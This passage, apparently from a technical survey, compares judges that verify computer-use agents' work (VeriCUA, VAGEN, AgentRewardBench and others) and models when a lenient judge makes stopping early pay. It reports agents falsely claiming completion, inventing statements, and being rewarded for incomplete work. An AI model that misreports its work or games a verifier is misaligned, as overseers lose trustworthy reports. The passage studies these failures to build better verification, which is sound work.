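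### "One video" means one new video

The instructions for writing requirements state that counts are exact. "Take one video" means "exactly one new video was created, not at ...", and "new" means created since the start of the run. The same rule covers sets, so a request to log the reimbursable transactions requires logging all of those transactions and no others.

In one test on an Android phone, the user asked for one video, but the agent recorded three clips and reported that it had completed the task. VeriCUA read the media store, the phone's own record of its photos and videos, and rejected the run. Two other judges accepted it. One saw only the instruction and the final screenshot, which may well look the same after three clips as after one. The other, a script that a model had written for the task, had full access to the phone but may have checked only that a video existed.

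The script could have read the same records, so access to them was not enough to prevent the error. A judge also has to check the exact number of new items. Sun and colleagues do not report separate results for tasks that specify a quantity, so this case shows that the rule can catch an extra item but not how often it does.

### Results on live machines

Sun and colleagues compared the three judges on phone tasks (AndroidWorld), desktop tasks (OSWorld) and tasks in scientific software (ScienceBoard). The agents and all three judges used Gemini 3 Flash. Each benchmark's official checking program supplied the correct verdicts. Abstentions count as rejections in every column of the table except the last.

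| Environment | Judge | False positive rate | Successful runs accepted | Runs decided | Accuracy on decided runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Final screenshot | 15.4% | 69.7% | 100% | 78.4% |
| AndroidWorld | Generated script | 16.9% | 84.8% | 100% | 82.4% |
| AndroidWorld | VeriCUA | 7.7% | 87.9% | 82% | 95.1% |
| OSWorld | Final screenshot | 27.9% | 75.0% | 100% | 73.4% |
| OSWorld | Generated script | 25.9% | 78.1% | 100% | 75.9% |
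| OSWorld | VeriCUA | 13.9% | 71.3% | 78% | 88.7% |
| ScienceBoard | Final screenshot | 24.8% | 60.0% | 100% | 71.6% |
| ScienceBoard | Generated script | 21.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 76.9% |
| ScienceBoard | VeriCUA | 5.4% | 60.0% | 70% | 91.6% |

VeriCUA accepted far fewer failed runs in every environment, though the AndroidWorld result is based on very few cases. Other figures in the paper imply 41 failed runs there, of which VeriCUA accepted three, the screenshot judge six and the script eight. These counts give slightly different rates from the reported ones. A judge that sees only one screenshot is also a weak baseline.

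Some of the advantage comes from abstaining, because a judge that gives no verdict cannot accept a failed run. The OSWorld figures imply that VeriCUA abstained on about 79 of 361 runs, and roughly half of those had succeeded. It accepted about 17% of the failed runs it did decide, still well below the screenshot judge's 27.9%, but the runs it decided were probably easier. When VeriCUA did not accept a successful OSWorld run, it had nearly always abstained rather than rejected it.

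Access to stored data mainly helped VeriCUA recognise success. With screen checks alone, it decided 45% of the AndroidWorld runs and accepted 57.6% of the successful ones. Adding code that read files and databases raised these figures to 82% and 87.9%, while false acceptances stayed at three. The low false positive rate therefore seems to come more from strict rules about evidence than from access to the records. Image checks also helped on a set of mostly difficult AndroidWorld runs, where adding one pass with them to three passes without them raised agreement with the official verdicts from 80.9% to 87.0%.

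VeriCUA accepts fewer successful runs as the number of hard requirements grows, because it has to confirm every one. For the delivery form, a single requirement that the saved record match all fourteen values would avoid much of this drop, since one query could check them together.

In the first AndroidWorld test, VeriCUA used about 39,000 tokens and 97 seconds per run, compared with 16,000 tokens and 60 seconds for the generated script. Judging a recording from *OSReward* took 345,000 to 378,000 tokens because VeriCUA had to search the screenshots several times. It was also less accurate without access to the machine. On the hard *OSReward* recordings it scored 70.4%, about the same as rejecting every run would. Its average of success recall and fail recall was higher, though, at 68.3% compared with 50% for rejecting every run.

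### When the reference is wrong

Official checking programs also make mistakes. Sun and colleagues judge that about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false positives on OSWorld were successful runs that the official program had wrongly failed. If so, VeriCUA's actual false positive rate is much lower than 13.9%. The other judges' rates might fall as well, so it's unclear how the correction would affect the comparison.

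In a separate audit of 814 recorded runs, VeriCUA's verdict contradicted the official one in 81. A model from another family then judged those 81 runs without access to either verdict. It agreed with VeriCUA on 51 and with the official program on 20, and reached no firm verdict on the other 10. But this model had only the log and at most ten screenshots, so it could not have settled a case that depended on the application's stored data.

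Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, had people check the official OSWorld verdicts for runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their judge, VAGEN, had a precision of 79.2% against the official verdicts and 94.0% against the human ones, so many of its acceptances that had looked wrong were correct. A program that reads the application state can still check the wrong place or reject a valid solution its author did not expect.

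### Other judges that can investigate

VAGEN starts with the evidence that takes the least work to check, which is the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. If these don't show whether the agent succeeded, it looks at earlier screenshots. It inspects the environment, by running commands or operating the interface, only if those aren't enough either. It agreed with the human verdicts on 92.9% of Claude's runs, compared with 84.7% for a judge that read all the actions and the last 15 screenshots. The reported precision and recall imply that VAGEN accepted about 11% of the failed runs and the other judge about 24%.

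VAGEN's accuracy depended more on operating the interface than on running code. Measured against the official verdicts, it fell from 83.1% to 79.4% when VAGEN could not operate the interface, but only to 82.0% when it could not run shell commands or Python. VAGEN can often reach the same information by opening the right page. Stopping early is risky when checking a count, however, because if the final screenshot shows a newly recorded video, VAGEN might accept the run before it discovers the other two. When a task specifies a quantity, the judge should therefore check the stored records even if the final screen looks convincing.

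A judge that operates the interface can change the evidence, for instance by pressing "Add to cart" again. VeriCUA prevents this by allowing only a fixed list of read operations, and it checks that the stored data it reads has not changed. Cui and colleagues found that VAGEN remained accurate when they prohibited it from changing key evidence, so most checks do not require such changes.

In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much better the same model judges when it can investigate. They collected 516 runs on 155 tasks involving web research, files, databases and office software. For all but the research tasks, they replayed the agent's recorded actions to recreate the final state, which the judge could inspect. Replaying the supplier messages would send them again, so a saved snapshot is safer for tasks like that. They scored judges by F1, which combines precision and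 recall into one number.

| Judge | Overall F1 | Files | Databases | Presentations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, without tools | 59.0 | 60.4 | 65.5 | 45.1 |
| GPT-5 mini, with tools | 72.4 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, without tools | 64.5 | 60.3 | 66.3 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with tools | 77.3 | 72.6 | 72.7 | 83.1 |

Tools helped both models overall, but surprisingly little on database tasks, where a query can return an exact count. Roughly half of the database runs succeeded, so a judge that accepted every run would get an F1 of about 67, and GPT-5 mini with tools did no better. Querying a database doesn't help much if the judge asks the wrong question or misreads the result. DeepSeek-V3.2's scores improved when it could take more steps to investigate, but not when it could reason at greater length.

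A judge's expectations may also influence its verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) is about confirmation bias in judges that can inspect an agent's work. Wang and colleagues test for a related weakness by telling their judge that its correct verdict is wrong and asking it to investigate again. They keep a task only if the judge returns to the correct verdict.

### Live websites

A company can give a judge access to its own database, but the office manager can't give it access to a shop's database, so the judge may have only the cart page. That is often enough to check the number of notebooks, because the page shows the quantity the shop has stored, and a screenshot of the cart from before the run can serve as the snapshot.

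The judge has to check the same cart the agent used, though. Many shops tie a cart to a browser session, so a judge that opens the shop in a fresh browser might find an empty cart. The judge in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) can reuse the agent's session, including its open tabs. A judge should also read the quantity in each row rather than rely on the number beside the cart icon, which may count products instead of units and show seven identical notebooks as 1.

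Another option is to record what the browser sends. *ClawBench* (2026) tests agents on live websites without placing real orders. A person identifies the request that would complete each task. When the agent triggers that request, the software saves its contents and blocks it before it reaches the website. For an order, the contents could include the exact quantity. The method depends on a single final request, so it excludes tasks with a chain of irreversible steps, such as messaging twelve suppliers. A variant could record all twelve requests and let them through, but a request shows only what the browser sent, not whether the supplier's system accepted it.

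The judge needs separate confirmation of each supplier message, such as a "Thank you" page in the recording. Some suppliers may also email a receipt to the office manager, and the judge could search the manager's inbox for receipts that arrived after the run began. A missing receipt would not prove that a message failed, since some websites don't send them. If a message has neither a confirmation page nor a receipt, the judge should label the requirement unknown rather than rely on the agent's own account.

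## How often judges accept incomplete work, and what that teaches an agent

When no stored record can settle a count, the verdict depends on the judge alone. The benchmarks that compare judges' verdicts with human labels mix many kinds of task, and none of those described below measures quantity errors separately. We therefore have to infer how a judge would do on the twelve supplier messages from overall error rates and analyses of individual mistakes.

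*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 judges on 1,302 web agent runs labeled by experts. No judge's precision exceeded 70%, so about 30% or more of the runs each judge accepted had failed. For one agent's runs on WebArena, a set of tasks on self-hosted websites, the experts labeled 33.3% successful, while a GPT-4o judge accepted 52.6%. Even if that judge accepted every successful run, it must also have accepted at least 29% of the failed ones, which is its false positive rate. GPT-4o is now an old model, but newer benchmarks still find high false positive rates.

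The Youtu-Agent Team built *CUARewardBench* (2025) from 272 desktop runs, of which 133 had failed. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), Wang, Gu and colleagues used 931 phone runs, of which 439 had failed, and combined six judge designs with five models. The table shows rates for a few of the judges, calculated from the recall and related measures that the two papers report.

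| Runs | Judge | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | GLM-4.5V, lenient prompt | 29.3% | 7.2% |
| Desktop | GLM-4.5V, strict prompt | 16.5% | 23.0% |
| Phone | SPA-Bench design, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40.2% | 1.8% |
| Phone | SPA-Bench design, GPT-5-mini | 14.9% | 4.5% |
| Phone | Simple design, Gemini 3 Flash | 15.3% | 3.7% |
| Phone | A3 design with sub-goals, GPT-5-mini | 6.0% | 36.2% |

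Changing only the prompt or only the model can roughly halve the false positive rate. The A3 design in the last row splits the task into necessary sub-goals and looks for evidence of each, which is close to checking every supplier separately. It accepted the fewest failed runs of all 30 judges but rejected more than a third of the successful ones. It may have rejected so many partly because each additional sub-goal is another chance to miss evidence.

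The Youtu-Agent Team also tried a panel of three judges that gave a verdict only when all three agreed. The reported figures imply that the panel accepted about 7% of the failed runs and gave no verdict on about 35% of all runs. Like VeriCUA, the panel gains reliability by leaving doubtful runs undecided.

Even the newer scores may be weak evidence of how well judges verify long counts. Only 12 of the 931 phone runs had more than 48 screenshots. When Wang and colleagues limited a GPT-5-mini judge to eight screenshots per run, it lost some of the evidence in 62% of the runs, but its accuracy fell only from 90.8% to 89.6%. This suggests that few of the tasks required many separate pieces of evidence.

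### The errors closest to a miscount

Wang and colleagues examined the runs that at least four of five judge designs got wrong when all five used the same model. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B there were 78 such runs, and 71 of them were false acceptances. In 27 of these, the agent had met only some of the requirements. In another 27, it had broken a specific condition, a category whose definition mentions dates, quantities and words such as "nearest". The published examples are a note that the agent typed but never saved and a parking lot that was not the nearest one, so it is unclear how many of these 54 runs involved a number.

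GPT-5-mini had the opposite tendency. Of its 48 such runs, 30 were false rejections. In one, the user named several songs to add to a music player's queue. The agent added them through a menu but never opened the queue, so no screenshot showed the result, and the judges rejected a successful run. The same problem arises with the supplier messages when there is no "Sent" folder.

The analysis in *CUARewardBench* covers 53 errors by GLM-4.5V with the strict prompt:

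| Source of the error | Number |
|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning from correct observations | 19 |
| Misread screenshot | 16 |
| Misunderstood action | 9 |
| Missing knowledge of the software | 8 |
| Evidence absent from the screenshots | 1 |

A count could go wrong under any of these headings. In the example closest to an unfinished set, an agent had to strike through a line of text and missed the last few characters, but the judge accepted the run. Like eleven messages out of twelve, the result was nearly complete and looked right at a glance.

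In *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed 63 errors by a model that scores individual steps. In 12 of them (19.0%), the model ignored a condition in the instruction. These conditions included numeric targets, but also working directories, time ranges and the words "on sale". The 19% is a share of errors in scoring single steps, so it doesn't measure how often verdicts on whole runs are wrong.

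A benchmark for quantity errors could start with complete runs and remove one item from each. *trajectory-judge* applies this method to other faults. It takes correct runs at a simulated customer-support desk, changes one step in each, and compares how often a judge flags the faulty runs and the originals. In four categories where the fault did not change the reply, a judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so it had not detected the faults.

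### Why judges lean towards acceptance

Claims in an agent's reasoning can mislead a judge, just as those in its final answer can. In one run that Lù and colleagues describe, the agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and accepted the run. Withholding the agent's reasoning from the judge would prevent this, but the reasoning can also help. When Wang and colleagues gave a GPT-5-mini judge three screenshots per run, adding the agent's reasoning raised the judge's accuracy from 87.1% to 88.8%.

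Of the 71 false acceptances with Qwen, 17 came from screens that only looked like success. In one case, the user wanted the cheapest flight on a certain date. The screen showed flights for the right route and date, but the agent never identified the cheapest one. The final screen may also have misled the judge that accepted three video clips when the user wanted one. In another run from Lù and colleagues, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent stopped after putting it in the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it.

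In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) found that models also accept too many failed runs when they see none of the agent's own text. They tested 14 model configurations on screenshots and actions from about 1,300 web and desktop runs. The models accepted between 22% and 66% of the failed runs. The researchers call this tendency agreement bias. It was worse in weaker models and when the run came from a stronger agent.

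On the web tasks, taking a majority vote over several verdicts hardly helped, raising the share of failed runs that one judge caught from 47% to 48%. That judge could answer "partial success", which counted as a rejection. When it had to choose between success and failure, it caught only 36%. A middle option may be especially useful for incomplete sets, because it lets a judge acknowledge that ten messages were sent without accepting the run.

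### Stating expectations before seeing the run

The remedy that Andrade and colleagues propose has two steps. The model first receives only the task $q$ and the opening screenshot $s_0$, and writes down what a successful run should look like. It then judges the full trajectory $\tau$ with its own expectations $k$ in view:

$$k \sim P(\cdot \mid q, s_0), \qquad \text{verdict} \sim P(\cdot \mid q, \tau, k).$$

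The model writes $k$ before it sees what the agent did, so it cannot adjust the standard to fit the run. The table shows error rates with and without this step for six of the models.

| Model | False positive rate, without | False positive rate, with | False negative rate, without | False negative rate, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 66% | 49% | 4% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 60% | 35% | 4% | 8% |
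| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 24% | 6% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 22% | 10% | 13% |
| o4, with reasoning | 29% | 18% | 12% | 14% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 22% | 13% | 14% | 15% |

All 14 configurations accepted fewer failed runs, by 8 to 25 percentage points, and most rejected slightly more successful ones. Some of these extra rejections came from stricter standards. For example, a judge might reject an agent that bought the cheapest product without checking that it was the cheapest.

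Shang and colleagues use a similar step when they score parts of a run. Their model first writes the target state and the exact conditions, including values and thresholds. Without this reference, the share of bad steps it recognised fell from 73.9% to 65.2%. The model can see the agent's text while it writes the reference, so this is a weaker safeguard against adjusting the standard to fit that text.

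A useful expectation for the notebooks would be "the cart holds exactly seven". The delivery form is harder because the opening screenshot may show only nine of its fourteen fields. The judge should write that it needs to find out how many fields the form has, because committing to nine would replace one error with another.

### When an agent stops early

Judges need to catch incomplete sets because agents produce them, like the agent that entered two of five files into an insurance form. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), by Alibaba's MAI-UI Team, lists "Quantity and Multi-Target Completeness" among six error patterns that recur across applications. The team says that training on successful demonstrations does not explicitly suppress such errors, so it adds a reinforcement learning stage called Action RL, which combines data aimed at the six patterns with rewards for individual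 actions.

Whether a judge detects an early stop depends largely on the agent's final message. In *trajectory-judge*, 50 of the artificial faults made the agent stop before acting and send a holding message. The judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged all 50, but it also flagged about a third of the matching correct runs.

A model then worked at the support desk itself for 60 runs. An automatic checker found faults in 13 of them, and in all 13 the agent had stopped early. This time the reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13, but also 18 of the 47 runs that the checker had passed. A judge that saw every step and was told to check each one flagged 6 of the 13 and 4 of the 47. In the seven faulty runs it missed, the agent looked up the order, then stopped and wrote a reply that made the issue sound resolved. The sample is small, and the same model served as agent and judge, but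 the results suggest that checking each recorded step does not reliably reveal a missing step.

A judge that can see an agent's steps can catch a false claim to have contacted all twelve suppliers, but only if it compares the claim with the steps. In *trajectory-judge*, 50 runs followed the correct procedure but ended with an invented statement, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription. The step-checking judge caught only 9 of them, and 8 of those 9 contained the same invented sentence, one of four used across the runs. It would be sensible to explicitly instruct the judge to compare every number in the agent's reply with the recorded steps.

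### When stopping early earns more reward

If a judge's verdict is the reward, its errors can give an agent a higher expected reward for stopping early than for trying to finish. Suppose an agent has messaged ten of the twelve suppliers, so $m = 2$ items remain. Each remaining item succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. Assume for now that a failed item ends the run with no reward and that the judge accepts every complete run.

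An agent that continues earns the reward with probability $p^m$. An agent that stops and reports success earns it with probability $a$, the rate at which the judge accepts runs with $m$ items missing. Stopping therefore pays when

$$a > p^m.$$

With $p = 0.97$ and $m = 2$, the threshold is $0.97^2 \approx 94\%$. The ten messages already sent do not matter, because they are the same under both choices. The threshold falls quickly for less reliable agents and for larger omissions:

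| Items left out | $p = 0.97$ | $p = 0.90$ | $p = 0.80$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 90% | 80% |
| 2 | 94% | 81% | 64% |
| 5 | 86% | 59% | 33% |

An agent can learn to stop early without working out that the judge accepts incomplete work. Many training studies use GRPO, an algorithm that runs the agent several times on the same task and reinforces the runs that score above the group's average. If some runs happen to stop early and the judge accepts them more often than the longer runs succeed, training makes early stopping more common.

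A threshold of 94% is well above every false positive rate that Andrade and colleagues measured, while a threshold of 33% is below the rates of 12 of their 14 configurations. But those rates are averages over all failed runs, and $a$ is the acceptance rate for one kind of failure. A run with ten of twelve messages probably looks more convincing than a typical failed run, and two missing items should be harder for a judge to notice than five.

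**False rejections lower the threshold.** If the judge rejects a share $b$ of complete runs, continuing earns the reward with probability $(1-b)p^m$, so stopping pays when

$$\frac{a}{1-b} > p^m.$$

The Universal Verifier rejected almost a third of successful runs, which would lower the 94% threshold to about 64%. It would still normally reward finishing, because it accepted only 1% to 8% of failed runs. A stricter judge therefore discourages early stopping only if it reduces $a$, the rate at which it accepts incomplete work, by a larger proportion than $1-b$, the rate at which it accepts complete work. Stating expectations first does this for GPT-4.1 Mini, lowering $a/(1-b)$ from about 0.63 to 0.38.

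The condition is always met if the judge cannot tell complete runs from incomplete ones, for example because it can view only five confirmations. Then $a = 1-b$ and the ratio is 1, which exceeds $p^m$ for any agent that sometimes fails. If the judge accepts every run that shows five confirmations, an agent with $p = 0.97$ earns the reward 86% of the time by stopping after five messages and 69% of the time by attempting all twelve. Making this judge stricter reduces both rewards by the same proportion, so stopping early still earns more.

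**The penalty for a failed item matters most.** The calculation so far assumes that one failure forfeits the reward. That is realistic if a wrong click empties the cart or the agent runs out of steps before it can finish. Often, however, an agent can skip a supplier whose form does not work and continue with the next one. Suppose a failed item rules out any reward only in a share $f$ of cases, and in the rest the judge accepts the incomplete run at the usual rate $a$. Stopping then pays when

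$$a > \frac{(1-b)\,p^m}{p^m + f\,(1-p^m)}.$$

With $f = 1$, this is the earlier condition. With $f = 0.5$ and no false rejections, the threshold in the main example rises from 94% to 97%. With $f = 0$, the condition becomes $a > 1-b$, so an agent that can safely try the last two messages benefits from skipping them only if the judge accepts incomplete runs more often than complete ones.

Retries help in a similar way, by raising $p$. A penalty for long runs hurts, because it gives the agent a reason to stop even when the judge treats both choices alike.

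### What happened when judges supplied the reward

Training experiments show that the choice of judge affects an agent's success rate over all tasks, but they don't measure how often agents leave out items. Wang and colleagues trained the same phone agent with four sources of reward and tested it with the benchmark's own checking program.

| Source of reward | Accuracy of the reward | Precision of the reward | Best success rate, easy tasks | Best success rate, all tasks |
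|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking program | 94.6% | – | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini judge | 92.2% | – | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 judge | 88.8% | 93.7% | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B judge | 88.8% | 80.2% | 39.9% | 26.4% |

The last two judges were equally accurate, but the one that wrongly accepted fewer runs produced a slightly better agent. This fits the view that false acceptances do more damage than false rejections. But the evidence is weak, because the two agents tied at 25.9% on all tasks at the end of training. The checking program also had an advantage, since it supplied both the reward and the final test.

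Wan and colleagues reached a different result when they compared model judges with checking programs on new tasks. Their judge, SeekJudge, first writes a text timeline of the run, describing which element each action hit and what changed between the screenshots before and after it. It then reads the timeline and can query one screenshot per round, for up to eight rounds. In a run with twelve confirmation pages, it could therefore inspect at most eight and would depend on the timeline for the rest.

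They trained two agents on web, presentation and operating-system tasks. The table gives success rates on tasks the agents had not trained on, again measured by the official programs.

| Source of reward | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking programs | 22.9% | 30.2% | 26.5% |
| CUAJudge | 24.5% | 25.1% | 24.8% |
| OS-Themis | 22.5% | 25.6% | 24.1% |
| SeekJudge | 28.0% | 31.6% | 29.8% |

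SeekJudge's average lead of 3.3 points over the programs is nearly three times its standard error, though most of the lead comes from UI-TARS. The programs gave the best results on the training tasks, so SeekJudge's advantage appeared only when the agents had to generalise. Errors in the programs may also have contributed to the lead. When people reviewed 71 runs on which a program and another model judge disagreed, they agreed with the judge more often than with the program.

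SeekJudge won without limiting itself to the safest runs. On a separate set of deliberately difficult runs, it recognised 80.8% of the successful ones, while small versions of CUAJudge and OS-Themis recognised 62.1% and 51.5%. Its precision was 68.6%, slightly below their 72.0% and 71.3%. The number of successful runs a judge rewards matters as well as the share of its rewards that are correct, and comparing false positive rates alone would have missed SeekJudge's advantage in the number.

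The form of the reward may also have helped. Instead of a simple yes or no, SeekJudge gives

$$R = S^{\text{traj}} + \frac{2}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} S_k^{\text{step}},$$

where $S^{\text{traj}}$ is a score for the whole run, $S_k^{\text{step}}$ is a score for step $k$, and $N$ is the number of steps. The score for the whole run takes into account how much of the task the agent completed, so ten messages can earn less than twelve without earning nothing. The second term is an average, and leaving out two well-executed messages barely changes it. The penalty for stopping early therefore has to come mainly from the first term, or from a low score for the step in which the agent falsely reports success.

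Shang and colleagues keep the official verdict on the final state and add a model's step scores to it. They trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on three desktop applications. Averaged over three test runs, the agent's success rate rose from 22.6% to 30.4% with the official verdict alone, to 31.4% with SeekJudge's step scores added, and to 34.5% with their own step scores added instead. In one example, an agent never found a browser's "Do Not Track" setting but reported that the task was done. The scoring model gave some credit for opening the right menus and none for the false report.

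The MAI-UI Team also divides the work between models and programs. For Qwen-UI-Agent, a model judge selects useful steps from recorded runs, including failed ones, for the agent to imitate. For reinforcement learning on whole tasks, the team wants a more precise signal, so it builds programs that check the final state. It does so although writing and validating a program for each task remains slow, even with help from strong models.
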